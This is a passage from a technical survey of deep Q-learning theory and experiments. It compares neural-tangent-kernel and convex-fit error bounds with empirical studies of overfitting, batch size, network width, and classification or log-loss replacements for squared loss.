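All these bounds assume an exact solution to each regression, possibly with a norm limit or penalty. DQN takes only 10,000 gradient steps between synchronisations, each on a minibatch of 32 transitions. These 320,000 random draws cover only about 27% of a buffer of a million transitions, so most of the buffer has no direct effect on that round's fit.

After a short run of gradient descent, the network may have a much higher training loss than the minimiser, which weakens the one-step bound. It may also have fitted less of the noise, because its weights have had little time to change. Finding out which effect is larger requires an analysis of gradient descent itself.

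If training changes the weights of an extremely wide network by a total distance B, spread over 2m hidden units, a typical unit moves by only B/√(2m), so for most inputs it stays on the same side of its ReLU's threshold. The network's output is therefore almost linear in its weights, with features fixed by the random initial values. This makes the squared loss almost convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The neural tangent kernel, which describes this regime, measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of the network's gradients at those inputs.

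Fan and colleagues use the kernel in an appendix to replace exact minimisation with training. They analyse a network with one hidden layer, in which only the incoming weights change. Every round starts again from the same initial weights and takes a number of gradient steps proportional to m, with a fresh transition for each step. After each step, the algorithm moves the weights back to within distance B of their starting point if necessary. The expected policy loss is then of order

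φ · γ / (1 − γ)² · (B^(3/2) · m^(−1/4) + B^(5/4) · m^(−1/8))

plus the error from the initial guess. This result covers both optimisation and sampling error. However, halving the m^(−1/8) term takes 256 times as many units and 256 times as many transitions, and every Bellman update must belong to a particular subset of the kernel class.

Xu and Gu (2019), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation*, allow several layers and data that arrive in order from a single trajectory. Their algorithm has neither a replay buffer nor a target network. It takes one gradient step per transition, treating the target as a constant, and keeps each layer's weights within a distance of order m^(−1/2) of their initial values, where m is the width. For m = 10,000, a layer can change by only about one part in 10,000, ignoring constants. After T steps, the average squared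 distance from Q* is at most of order

(projection error)/(1 − γ)² + 1/√T + m^(−1/6)

up to logarithms and the time the trajectory takes to forget its past. The projection error is the squared distance from Q* to the linearised networks within the permitted region.

For the last term to be as small as 1/√T, the width m must be of order T³. A million steps would require 10^18 units per layer. At a width of 512, the size of the Atari network's fully connected layer, m^(−1/6) is 0.35 before multiplying by constants. For an agent that has to explore, *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Kernel and Neural Function Approximations* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2020) requires a still larger width, of order T^13 for T episodes, or 10^39 units for 1,000 episodes.

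Xu and Gu also assume that the policy collecting the data is close to the greedy policy. For a table with one entry per state-action pair, this requires the data-collecting policy to choose the action whose entry has the largest absolute value with probability above γ², whichever action that is. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is about 0.98, and two actions cannot both exceed it. The condition is less demanding when actions share features.

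The proof also has a gap, because it treats the Bellman update followed by projection onto the network class as a contraction with factor γ. This combination can expand distances, as in the divergent two-state example. The condition on the policy prevents this for functions in the linearised class, but Q* may lie outside that class. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² therefore does not follow from the argument.

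A more recent analysis is closer to DQN's training procedure. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, include frozen targets and changing minibatches. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays constant even when the batch changes, so they can calculate the network's predictions at any time. For a fixed batch with inputs X and targets y, the predictions f_t satisfy

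f_t(X) − y = e^(−Θt) · (f_0(X) − y)

where Θ is the matrix of kernel values between the inputs. The part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks by a factor of e^(−λt). If the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.001, for example, training until t = 10 almost eliminates one component and leaves 99% of the other. A short period between synchronisations therefore completes only part of the regression.

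St-Arnaud and colleagues prove that the kernel matrix is invertible, so long training on a fixed dataset would fit every target exactly. They assume deterministic environments, so the targets contain no noise and fitting them exactly does no harm at the sampled pairs. The theory describes optimisation and does not bound the error at new state-action pairs as a function of n. In their tests on a deterministic grid, an exploration strategy based on the formula needed fewer samples than standard deep Q-learning.

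Kernel analyses also exclude feature learning, which is much of what deep networks are used for. In these analyses, the features stay close to their random initial values, whereas the convolutional layers of a practical agent can learn to detect objects that matter for the game.

### Solving each fit as a convex problem

*On the Global Convergence of Fitted Q-Iteration with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization* (Gaur, Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2022) avoids the restriction to small weight changes by replacing ordinary gradient descent on the weights with convex optimization. Each hidden unit is active on some of the n sampled inputs and zero on the others. Once this pattern is fixed, the unit's output on the sample is linear in its weights. One can therefore list all possible patterns, assign a separate weight vector to each, and solve a convex least-squares problem. If the network has enough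 units, the solution converts back into a two-layer ReLU network with the smallest possible training loss.

The list is finite but usually far too long. For inputs of rank q, the number of patterns is at most of order q · (n/q)^q, which is about 10^27 for q = 5 and a million samples. Gaur and colleagues therefore use a random selection of patterns and assume that this adds an error of at most ε_D. Their theorem bounds the policy's loss by

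ε + 2φγ/(1 − γ)² · (√ε_bias + ε_D)

with a total of about ε^(−2) · (1 − γ)^(−4) transitions, up to logarithms. Here ε_bias measures how well the networks can approximate the Bellman updates, and φ limits the largest density ratio. The algorithm also needs a simulator or a similar source of independent transitions from chosen state-action pairs.

Unlike the kernel analyses, this method allows the weights to move far from their initial values and does not require the width to grow like a high power of the sample size. However, it does not cover deep networks or DQN's training procedure. Gaur and colleagues also criticise Xu and Gu's bound because its linearisation error contains a factor of √(log T) and therefore increases with T. The error does increase at a fixed width, but it tends to zero if the width grows like T³.

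The table compares the leading terms of the bounds. It excludes fixed approximation errors and uses β = 2 and d = 4 for Feng and colleagues.

| Analysis | Network | How it computes each fit | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Deep, norm at most M | Exact minimiser | 512 times |
| Long, Han and E | Kernel or two-layer, penalised norm | Exact minimiser | 16 times |
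| Fan and colleagues, appendix | Two-layer, width proportional to steps | Gradient descent near the initial weights | 256 times |
| Xu and Gu | Deep, width of order T³ | One gradient step per transition, near the initial weights | 16 times |
| Gaur and colleagues | Two-layer | Convex problem with sampled patterns | 4 times |

The last row looks much better than the others because its theorem moves most of the difficulty into ε_bias. Gaur and colleagues require the networks to approximate every function with values between 0 and V_max, under every distribution, with a mean squared error of at most ε_bias. Some of these functions switch between 0 and V_max at random on an extremely fine grid. A network with a fixed number of units cannot do much better on them than predicting V_max/2 everywhere, so ε_bias is at least about V_max²/4, and the bound is vacuous. The proof only needs accurate approximations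 of the Bellman updates that occur, so a smoothness assumption could fix this.

But smoothness would not preserve the fast rate in general. For β = 2 and r = 4, the example with a bump in each cube shows that any method needs on the order of ε^(−4) transitions to guarantee a loss of ε. With only ε^(−2) transitions, either the approximation errors remain or the theorem's unspecified constants grow as ε shrinks.

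## Experiments on sampling error, network size and targets

The covering bound is too loose to say how accurate a network like the 2015 Atari agent's should be, but on small problems with known Q* the errors can be measured directly. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, used eight such problems, including gridworlds, a discretised pendulum and a random graph, and compared three versions of fitted Q-iteration:

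- The exact version computes TQ at every state-action pair and fits the network to all of them, which leaves only the approximation error.
- The sampled version fits the network to random transitions from a chosen distribution, which adds estimation error.
- The replay version draws transitions from a buffer that the agent fills as it learns, so the data distribution also changes. This version is close to DQN.

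The networks had two hidden layers, with between 4 and 256 units in each.

### Approximation error without sampling

With exact updates, the one-step error comes entirely from functions that the network cannot represent. Fu, Kumar and colleagues ran this version to the end and compared the largest error of the result with the largest error of the network fitted directly to Q*. The two errors would be equal if representing Q* were the only difficulty.

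With small networks, fitted Q-iteration did much worse than the direct fit to Q*. With large networks, approximation caused little trouble. This agrees with the theory of Bellman completeness, since a small network may be unable to represent one of the intermediate functions on the way to Q*. Chen and Jiang warn that a larger class can have a larger inherent Bellman error. We saw no sign of this, but these problems could hardly have revealed it at the largest network sizes. They have finitely many states, so a wide enough network whose inputs distinguish the states can represent every possible table of values, and such a class is complete.

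Divergence of the kind shown in the two-state counterexample was rare on these problems. The largest estimate exceeded ten times the largest true value in only 0.9% of the runs with a network.

Changing targets are another suspected cause of instability. To test this, Fu, Kumar and colleagues slowed the changes by replacing the target TQ with α · TQ + (1 − α) · Q. This weakens the contraction by raising its factor from γ to 1 − α + αγ, which is 0.999 for γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. In most cases the ordinary update, α = 1, converged fastest and reached the best result. Only networks with 4 or 16 units per layer did slightly better with slower targets.

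The two-state example shows why slower targets are a limited remedy. Its error grows by a factor of 1.08 per round, and setting α = 0.1 reduces the factor only to 1.008, so the error still grows. Averaging can stabilise an iteration that overshoots. For example, an error that changes sign and grows by 5% each round has a factor of −1.05, which α = 0.1 changes to 0.795, so the error shrinks.

### Estimation error with fixed targets

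An experiment by Fu, Kumar and colleagues comes close to the setting of the one-step theorem. They saved the sequence of Q-functions from an ordinary training run, then repeated every regression with different amounts of data and computed the exact error of each fit. The saved functions supplied the targets, so the function to be learned did not change with the sample size.

The error fell as the sample grew, as the estimation term predicts, but they did not fit a rate, so the exponent remains untested. They found that transitions from the replay buffer gave a lower error than transitions from the current policy, even when they measured the error on the current policy's own state-action pairs. They attribute this to less overfitting and better coverage of the state space, which they say outweigh the mismatch between old and new policies.

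The one-step theorem assumes that each regression reaches the exact minimum of the training loss. In the replay version, which collected 32 new transitions per round, an intermediate number of gradient steps worked best. With too few steps the agent learned slowly, and with too many it could improve quickly at first and then overfit. Fu, Kumar and colleagues also trained every fit to convergence but kept the intermediate network with the smallest exact error, which raised returns modestly. A real agent could not do this because it would need to know the true Bellman update.

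These results are consistent with Schmidt-Hieber's lower bound for imperfect training, which is informative only when the gap between the training loss and its minimum is large compared with the estimation error. When the estimation error is large, as it was here, stopping training early can help.

### Broad sampling distributions

The coverage coefficient φ tends to be smaller when the data spread over everything policies can reach. Uniform sampling over M state-action pairs keeps κ(m) at or below √M for every m (about 32 for 1,000 pairs), and no other distribution has a better worst-case guarantee.

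Fu, Kumar and colleagues tested this with the exact version, in which every pair enters the regression and only the weights change. Three weightings gave the highest returns at all network sizes: uniform weights, the average distribution of all policies so far, and weights proportional to the current Bellman error. Returns generally increased with the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread. Performance had little relation to how much the weights changed between rounds.

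The results are less clear when the agent also has to collect its data. The table gives the average return in the replay version, on a scale where the optimal policy scores 1.

| Weighting of the buffer | 16 units per layer | 64 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Uniform over state-action pairs | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Current policy's distribution | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Optimal policy's distribution | 0.30 | 0.21 |
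| Prioritised replay | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Here uniform weights hardly helped, and the narrower distribution of the current policy did much better. Reweighting cannot add transitions that the buffer lacks, and putting a large weight on a few rare transitions makes the regression noisier. Prioritised replay, which draws transitions with large errors more often, did well at both sizes. So the advantage of a broad distribution is well supported when every state is available, but it does not extend to reweighting a limited buffer.

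### Why extra updates can hurt

Taking too many gradient steps per transition often makes an agent worse, even though reusing each transition should extract more information from it. Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, investigated why in simulated control tasks such as steering a swimming fish. They used soft actor-critic, a method for continuous actions. Because it cannot compare infinitely many actions, it trains a second network, the actor, to propose actions with high Q-values.

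They varied the number of updates per new transition between 1 and 20 and tested four explanations for the damage, mainly on the fish task, where it was greatest.

To test whether performance fell because worse policies collect worse data, they first trained every agent on the log of a single successful agent, revealing its transitions in their original order. More updates still reduced performance, even though all agents saw the same data.

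The distribution of the logged data changes over time. Li and colleagues shuffled the log to remove this drift, but the damage remained. Shuffling did not stop the targets from changing, because they come from the network itself.

The actor might also choose actions missing from the data, whose Q-values could be far too high. Li and colleagues compared the Q-values of the actor's choices with those of the logged actions. On the fish task, the gap barely changed while performance fell. In some other tasks, the gap grew as performance fell, so unfamiliar actions may explain part of the decline.

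The remaining explanation was overfitting. More updates per transition generally lowered the TD error on the training data, except at 20 updates. They raised the error on held-out transitions. To compare the explanations, Li and colleagues used each measurement to choose among agents with 1, 3, 9 and 20 updates per transition, and recorded how the chosen agent ranked by return. A rank of 1 is the best of the four, and choosing at random would give an average rank of 2.5.

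| Measurement used for the choice | Average rank, fish task | Average rank, seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value gap between chosen and logged actions | 2.28 | 1.82 |
| Bias of the Q-values | 2.22 | 1.70 |
| Training TD error | 2.44 | 1.70 |
| Validation TD error | 1.36 | 1.61 |

Validation TD error was clearly the best predictor of performance on the fish task. Averaged across all seven tasks, it led the next two measurements by only about 0.09, and each average had a standard error of about 0.05. The claim that it is the main cause of poor performance is therefore well supported for the fish task and plausible for the others.

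Li and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce overfitting, including dropout, weight decay and periodic resets of the network. These methods lowered the validation TD error when there were many updates. No single method worked on every task, so they trained several agents on a shared buffer, each with a different method, and let the one with the lowest validation TD error act. This often matched or outperformed the individual methods.

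The expected validation TD error is the squared one-step error plus the variance of the target. In the tests on logged data, this variance is essentially zero because the physics simulator is deterministic and Li and colleagues used the actor's average action in the target. The validation TD error therefore measures the squared one-step error, but with the Bellman operator for the actor's policy instead of the Bellman operator that takes a maximum over actions.

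Values can still be inaccurate when the one-step error is small, since at γ = 0.99 an error of 1 in every round can build up to 100. Errors that vary slowly across states can build up in the same way, and unlike a uniform error, they can change the ranking of actions.

### How much data an agent needs

If extra updates cause overfitting, smaller batches might compensate. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, tested this on 12 simulated control tasks with three algorithms, keeping the network size fixed. The best batch size and learning rate each fell as the number of updates per transition rose, following a power law.

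Let u be the number of updates per new transition and B the batch size. Over a long run, the program draws each transition about u · B times. With B fixed at 256, raising u from 1 to 8 increases this number from 256 to 2,048. A smaller batch would offset the increase, which is how Rybkin and colleagues explain the power law for the batch size. They attribute the power law for the learning rate to a different problem, in which a network gradually loses its ability to fit new targets.

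With these adjustments, the number of transitions needed to reach a given return is approximately

D_min + (b/u)^p

where D_min, b and p are constants fitted to the tasks. Suppose, for instance, that D_min = 100,000, b = 200,000 and p = 1. One update per transition then requires 300,000 transitions, and two updates require 200,000, but no number of updates brings the total below 100,000. The fitted formulas also predicted results at larger budgets and update ratios that Rybkin and colleagues had left out of the fit.

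A minimum data requirement agrees with the regression theory, because more gradient steps can bring each fit closer to the least-squares solution but cannot remove the estimation error, which depends on the sample. The agreement is only qualitative, since the formula relates data to the number of updates at a fixed return, while the theorems relate error to the sample size after exact minimisation. Rybkin and colleagues leave open whether their power laws have a theoretical basis.

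### Wide networks and large batches

In a follow-up, *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers also varied network size. They trained networks with widths from 256 to 4,096, batch sizes from 4 to 4,096, and between 1 and 8 updates per transition. They used two improved versions of soft actor-critic on simulated robots, including humanoids.

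Their detailed measurements come from a humanoid crawling task. Wider networks had lower TD errors on both the training data and the held-out transitions. Within the range tested, extra width did not cause ordinary overfitting.

Larger batches generally lowered the training error at every network width, but at widths of 256 and 512 the validation error stopped falling or rose as the batch grew. Wider networks could use larger batches before this happened. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues call the harm to small networks TD-overfitting.

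In their explanation, a small network has to use the same features for many states, so fitting the targets at some states changes the values at others, and these changes enter the next targets. A large batch gives a more precise gradient, so the network fits the poor targets more closely. The noise from a small batch weakens this effect.

Part of this account is still a conjecture. In the two-state example with one shared weight, random batches of any size produce the same average change in the weight, so smaller batches would add noise without stopping the average weight from diverging. If noise prevents divergence in a deep network, it must do so through the network's nonlinearity or the way it learns features.

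A more direct test supports the emphasis on targets. Alongside the main network, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues trained a second network on the main network's targets, without letting it influence those targets or the actor. The second network had a relatively high validation error, whatever its own width, when the main network had a width of 512. But when the main network had a width of 2,048, even second networks of width 512 or 1,024 fitted its targets well on held-out data.

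The width of the network that produced the targets therefore mattered more than the width of the network that fitted them. In terms of the bounds, TQ was harder to learn when Q came from a small network. The experiment does not establish why. A small network's targets may be rougher, or they may change more between updates. The main network also affects which transitions the agent collects, so the data differed as well as the targets.

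Fu, Rybkin and colleagues fitted a formula for the largest batch size that does not yet increase the validation error:

a / ( u^p · (1 + b · N^(−q)) )

where N is the model size and the other constants are fitted separately for this formula. The limit increases with N but levels off at a/u^p, so even a very large network has a largest useful batch. At eight updates per transition, the best batch size varied about 40-fold across network sizes.

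The exact batch size matters less than this range suggests. Reaching the same return required 30% more data with batches 8 to 16 times larger than the predicted best, and 52% more with batches 8 to 16 times smaller. The harm to small networks was thus measurable but usually moderate in these tasks.

### Batch-size tests in 2026

Later experiments partly confirm the effect of batch size. In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) repeated the test with networks of width 512 and found that standard TD learning did not reliably benefit from larger batches.

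They also report much more instability than the 2019 study. Their hardest task requires a simulated humanoid to cross a giant maze, which can take thousands of steps. The reward is −1 per step until the humanoid reaches the goal, so no true value is positive. But in 14 of 15 runs with ordinary one-step targets, the average estimate rose above zero and eventually exceeded 900 in magnitude. The agent solved none of the five tasks.

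The maze result is not directly comparable with the 0.9% divergence rate. With γ = 0.995, true values in the maze lie between −200 and 0, so an average of 900 is 4.5 times the largest possible magnitude. The 2019 study counted a run as divergent only when its largest estimate exceeded ten times the true maximum. The maze runs also combined a width of 512 with a batch of 8,192, which would be risky given TD-overfitting. Still, estimates this far outside the possible range show that a low divergence rate on small problems does not carry over to long tasks.

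The error-propagation theorem also gives its weakest guarantee on such tasks. At γ = 0.995, its multiplier 2γ/(1 − γ)² is 79,600. Adding up several observed rewards before using the network's estimate in the target passes errors through fewer rounds. In the maze, this raised the success rate from 0% to 38.4% with four rewards per target, but only to 6.1% with 64. Longer targets also depend on later actions in the log, which may be poor. Abraham and colleagues obtained 75.7% by keeping one-step targets and adding penalties for values that contradict the rewards along a logged trajectory.

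Park (2026) concludes in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* that a large fixed batch reduces performance on Atari games at every network size, but the results for individual games are more mixed. In the standard network, doubling the batch from 4,096 to 8,192 raised the score in eight of ten games. Increasing it to 16,384 raised the score in two games in a larger network and in four in the largest. Each result comes from three training runs.

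Batch size also has a different meaning in Park's algorithm, which has no replay buffer. The agent collects a batch, trains on it and discards it. In a run with a fixed number of game steps, a batch four times as large allows only a quarter as many updates. Some of the harm could therefore come from fewer updates rather than poor targets. When Park let the batch grow from 2,048 to 16,384 as the policy became more stable, the two larger networks improved on their default scores in eight and nine of ten games.

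In *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two actor-critic methods on fixed datasets for two maze tasks, increasing the batch size without changing the other settings. At a batch size of 4,096, both methods had a success rate of 0% on both tasks.

They compared these methods with one that looks for the smallest values satisfying a set of inequalities, instead of regressing on targets from an earlier network. One inequality, for example, requires the value of a stored action to be at least its reward plus γ times the value of the next state. With fixed settings, the method's success rate rose from 47.5% at a batch size of 256 to 53.7% at 4,096 on one maze, and from 17.4% to 39.9% on the other. It did not collapse at 8,192 either.

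This fits the view that large batches are harmful because of the targets, but the methods differ in many other ways, so it is not a controlled test. The two actor-critic methods might also have recovered with a different learning rate, and one of them had solved only 9% and 4% of the two tasks in its original published results.

### Predicted and measured effects of network size

The covering bound gives the best network size as a balance between approximation and estimation error. Solving the same balance for the amount of data makes it easier to compare with the experiments. With β = 2 and r = 4, and ignoring constants and logarithms, a network with N weights reaches a squared error of e when

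n = N / (e − 1/N)

For e = 0.002, a network with N = 1,000 weights needs the fewest samples, one million. A network with 256,000 weights would need about 128 million.

Fu, Rybkin and colleagues fitted a formula for the same kind of relationship, with the return in place of the error:

D_min + (a/u)^p + (b/N)^q

The fitted formula's average error was 10% on the configurations used for the fit and 18% on larger ones. According to the formula, a larger network always needs less data. Increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 multiplies the number of weights in each hidden layer by 256, the same factor as in the calculation above. Under the covering bound, the larger network would need 128 times as much data, but the measured requirement fell.

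Part of this improvement may be consistent with the theory, because the predicted best size rises steeply with the number of variables, to about 588,000 weights for 100 variables and a million samples. A humanoid's state has dozens of variables, so the narrowest networks may have been too small. But the exponent r/(2β + r) is always below 1, so the best number of weights stays below the number of samples, apart from constant factors. A single hidden layer of width 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, so a network with such a layer is larger than the predicted best size unless the agent collects more transitions than that.

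The 2019 experiments support the same conclusion. Networks with 256 units per layer did better with more data, so estimation error was present, but large networks still did better than small ones.

None of this contradicts the theorem. An upper bound can rise with N while the actual error falls, and only a matching lower bound for the trained network would turn the minimum of the bound into a prediction. The experiments also depart from the theorem's assumptions in ways that favour large networks:

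- Training does not find the exact least-squares solution. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues note that networks rarely fit their targets fully at any width, because the targets keep changing. A wide network that takes a limited number of steps can use only part of its class.
- The networks include normalisation and other forms of regularisation, so the number of weights overstates the variety of functions they can learn. A bound based on the norm of the weights need not grow with width, but nobody measured that norm in these runs.
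- The simulators are deterministic. Large parts of the one-step error bound come from noise in the targets, which is absent here apart from any randomness in the actor.
- Changing the width also changes Q and therefore TQ. The theorem assumes that one smoothness constant holds for all targets, however large the network.

The bounds also assume an exact maximum over finitely many actions, whereas in continuous control an actor only approximates the best action. The actor's errors enter the targets, but the bounds have no term for them.

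The second networks in the 2025 study avoid one of these complications because, for a given main network, those of different widths fitted the same targets. The wider ones did slightly better on held-out data, so the predicted overfitting did not appear. However, the targets still changed during training, and the second networks did not solve any regression exactly.

The experiments agree better with several qualitative predictions. More data reduced the one-step error when the targets were fixed. Small networks did worse because they could not represent some intermediate functions, as expected from Bellman completeness. Broad coverage helped when every state was available, and a low validation TD error was a useful but imperfect sign of a good policy.

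The rates are still untested. A direct test would freeze one Q, draw fresh samples of several sizes, and train networks of many widths to convergence on each. If the covering bound describes what limits these fits, the best width should grow with the sample size n, and the error should fall with the predicted exponent for a process with known smoothness.

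## Replacing the squared loss

The one-step theorem is about least squares, but other losses are also minimised by the conditional mean of the targets. Several Q-learning methods keep the Bellman targets, change the loss and learn better policies. Regression theory explains some of these gains, mainly those that arise when the noise in the targets varies between state-action pairs.

### Learning a value by classification

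To predict values with a classifier, we divide the range of possible returns into m bins with centres z₁, …, z_m. The network outputs a probability p̂_i for each bin, and its estimate of the Q-function is the mean, Σ p̂_i · z_i.

Suppose the bin centres are 0, 1, …, 10, and a transition has a reward of 0.6 and a largest next value of 3. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman target is 0.6 + 2.7 = 3.3. The table shows three ways to spread this number over the bins.

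| Encoding | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Bin 5 | Bin 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Two-hot | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.008 | 0.135 | 0.462 | 0.340 | 0.053 | 0.002 | 3.3 |

One-hot encoding rounds the target to the nearest bin, and a rounding error of 0.3 in the same direction in every round could build up to 3. Two-hot encoding divides the probability between the two neighbouring bins so that the mean equals the target. HL-Gauss places a normal distribution around the target, here with a standard deviation of 0.75 bin widths, and gives each bin the probability that falls inside it.

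Training minimises the cross-entropy, −Σ p_i · log p̂_i, where p_i is the target's probability for bin i and p̂_i is the network's. If the targets at one state-action pair are random, the best p̂ is the average of their bin probabilities. With two-hot targets, the mean of this p̂ equals the average target, so the network still estimates TQ. HL-Gauss targets introduce small errors, which grow near the ends of the range.

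According to *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a range that is too broad makes the bins coarse and loosens an upper bound on the mean-squared Bellman error.

C51, a 2017 method with 51 bins, also trains with cross-entropy, but it builds each target from the whole distribution that the network predicts at the next state, so it learns the distribution of the return.

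### Experiments with classification losses

The experiments that drew attention to this idea come from Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*. They replaced the squared loss with HL-Gauss in a range of existing systems:

| Task | Network | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single Atari games | Mixture of experts | About 30% |
| Many Atari games or variants at once | Large residual networks | 1.8 to 2.1 times the score |
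| Wordle, a word-guessing game | Transformer, 125 million weights | 40% |
| Grasping objects with a simulated robot | Transformer, 60 million weights | 67% |
| Chess without search | Transformer, 270 million weights | 70% |

In the chess experiment, the network learned move values from the Stockfish engine rather than from its own Bellman targets, and the comparison was between HL-Gauss and one-hot encoding. The result is therefore not evidence about Q-learning with squared loss.

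In ordinary DQN on 60 Atari games, HL-Gauss also did better than C51, while two-hot encoding did worse than squared loss. When one agent was trained on 63 variants of Asteroids, enlarging the network substantially reduced the score with squared loss and slightly raised it with HL-Gauss.

Later results show that cross-entropy does not always improve performance. *Is Value Functions Estimation with Classification Plug-and-play for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) tested it in three methods that learn from fixed datasets. On data from a simulated running robot that moved at random, cross-entropy lowered the methods' scores from 29.5 to 13.4, from 18.9 to 1.9 and from 28.2 to 10.0, and further tuning did not close the gap. On the robot's five other datasets, one method always did worse with cross-entropy, one did better on four, and the third had mixed results.

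### Bounds that shrink with the cost

Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, analysed fitted Q-iteration with a simpler classification loss. They let the agent minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, and scale the costs so that the discounted total lies between 0 and 1. For a prediction f and a target y, the log-loss is

−y · log f − (1 − y) · log(1 − f)

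This is the cross-entropy for two-hot encoding with only two bins, at 0 and 1.

Let v* be the expected total cost of the best policy, C the largest density ratio, which measures coverage, and N the number of functions in a complete class. After K rounds on independent transitions, the policy's excess cost is at most of order

1/(1 − γ)² · ( √(v* · C · log N / n) + C · log N / ((1 − γ)² · n) + γ^K )

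up to logarithms. If the best policy always reaches its goal without cost, v* is zero and the first term disappears. The excess cost then falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold takes 10 times as much data instead of 100.

The faster rate does not help with small samples. Whether v* is 0 or 1, the bound becomes informative only when n is of order C · log N / (1 − γ)⁴, which is 10⁸ · C · log N at γ = 0.99. With 100 times that many transitions, the bound is about 0.01 for v* = 0 and 0.1 for v* = 1, ignoring constants.

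The proof measures error as the difference between square roots. Minimising the log-loss makes the average of (√f − √(Tf))² of order log N / n. If the two roots differ by 0.01 at some state-action pair, the estimate could be off by about 0.01 when the true value is 0.25 (0.51² = 0.2601), but by only 0.0003 when the true value is 0.0001 (0.02² = 0.0004). The Bellman operator also shrinks this kind of distance to Q* by a factor of √γ, apart from the usual change of distribution, so the errors stay small over many rounds.

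### Why least squares misses the improvement

A random target between 0 and 1 with mean μ has a variance of at most μ(1 − μ), so targets with a mean near zero contain little noise. The log-loss takes advantage of this. For a prediction f close to μ, its expected value exceeds the minimum by about

(f − μ)² / (2μ(1 − μ))

which is a squared error divided by twice the largest possible variance. A small error at μ = 0.001 therefore counts about 250 times as much as the same error at μ = 0.5. Squared loss gives both errors the same weight, even though the data at μ = 0.001 are far more reliable.

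A counterexample by Foster and Krishnamurthy, which Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024), in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, present in a simplified form, shows the consequences for a single decision. With n = 10,000 it has these expected costs:

| Situation | Probability | Action 1 | Action 2 | Wrong prediction for action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.9999 | 0.0000125 | 0.00125 | 0.0025 |
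| Rare | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The actual cost of action 1 is always 0 or 1. The class contains the true function and one wrong function, which differ only in their predictions for action 1. An agent that uses the wrong function chooses action 2 in the common situation.

In about 16% of samples, the rare situation occurs once, action 1 happens to cost nothing there, and it costs nothing in the common situation either. The total losses for action 1 are then

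| Loss | True function | Wrong function |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Log-loss | 0.82 | 25 |

Under squared loss, the one noisy observation outweighs 9,999 small errors in the common situation, so least squares selects the wrong function, while log-loss selects the true one. Using the wrong function raises the agent's expected cost per decision by about 0.0012, which is 20 times the best policy's expected cost.

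If the class were a table with a free entry for each situation and action, both losses would give the same estimates, the average observed costs. The choice of loss matters only when a class has to accept more error in some places to reduce it in others.

*Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) relates the difference to how we measure error. A policy's loss depends on the mean absolute error, which can be much smaller than the root-mean-square error. For example, an error of 0.5 on one input in 10,000 gives a mean absolute error of 0.00005 and a root-mean-square error of 0.005. Minimising the absolute error would not work, because it estimates the median rather than the mean. If a target is 9 in 30% of transitions and 0 otherwise, its median is 0 but its mean is 2.7.

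### Tests on small control tasks

In the 2024 tests, training with log-loss produced much better policies than training with squared loss for driving an underpowered car up a hill. Training with log-loss on thousands of random attempts gave a nearly optimal policy even when only one attempt had succeeded. The best policy in this task has zero cost, which the theorem requires for its fastest rate. But the squared loss was not convex in this model's weights, so the optimiser may not have reached the minimum, and some of the gain could come from log-loss being easier to optimise.

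The 2025 pole-balancing experiment avoids this problem because every method could reach its minimum. With a small set of features, log-loss led to fewer failures than squared loss. With a larger set, the final results were similar, though learning was still fastest with log-loss. This agrees with the theory, since a more flexible class requires fewer trade-offs.

The evidence from deep networks is weaker. On the Atari game Seaquest, Ayoub and colleagues found that log-loss did better than squared loss and matched C51. On Asterix it did no better than squared loss, and both scored below C51.

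### From small costs to small variance

The log-loss uses the largest variance that a given mean allows, so it offers no advantage when costs are substantial but predictable. Wang and colleagues show this with one action that always costs 0.5 and another that costs either 0 or 1, with a slightly higher mean. The best policy's cost has no variance, but log-loss can still lead to an excess cost of order 1/√n.

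Fitting the whole distribution of costs with maximum likelihood can give a rate of 1/n when the variance is small. Plain maximum likelihood is not enough in this example, because for costs of 0 or 1 it is the same as minimising the log-loss. The guarantee that depends only on the best policy's variance needs a pessimistic version, which considers all distributions that fit the data almost equally well and selects the one with the highest predicted cost, and so avoids the uncertain action.

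In reinforcement learning, this approach requires a stronger form of Bellman completeness, in which the class contains the updated distributions as well as their means. The pessimistic search is also computationally intractable in general.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

All these bounds assume bounded targets. If rewards are occasionally enormous, a single target can dominate a least-squares fit. For example, if one of 100 targets is a million, it raises their average by about 10,000 but hardly affects their median.

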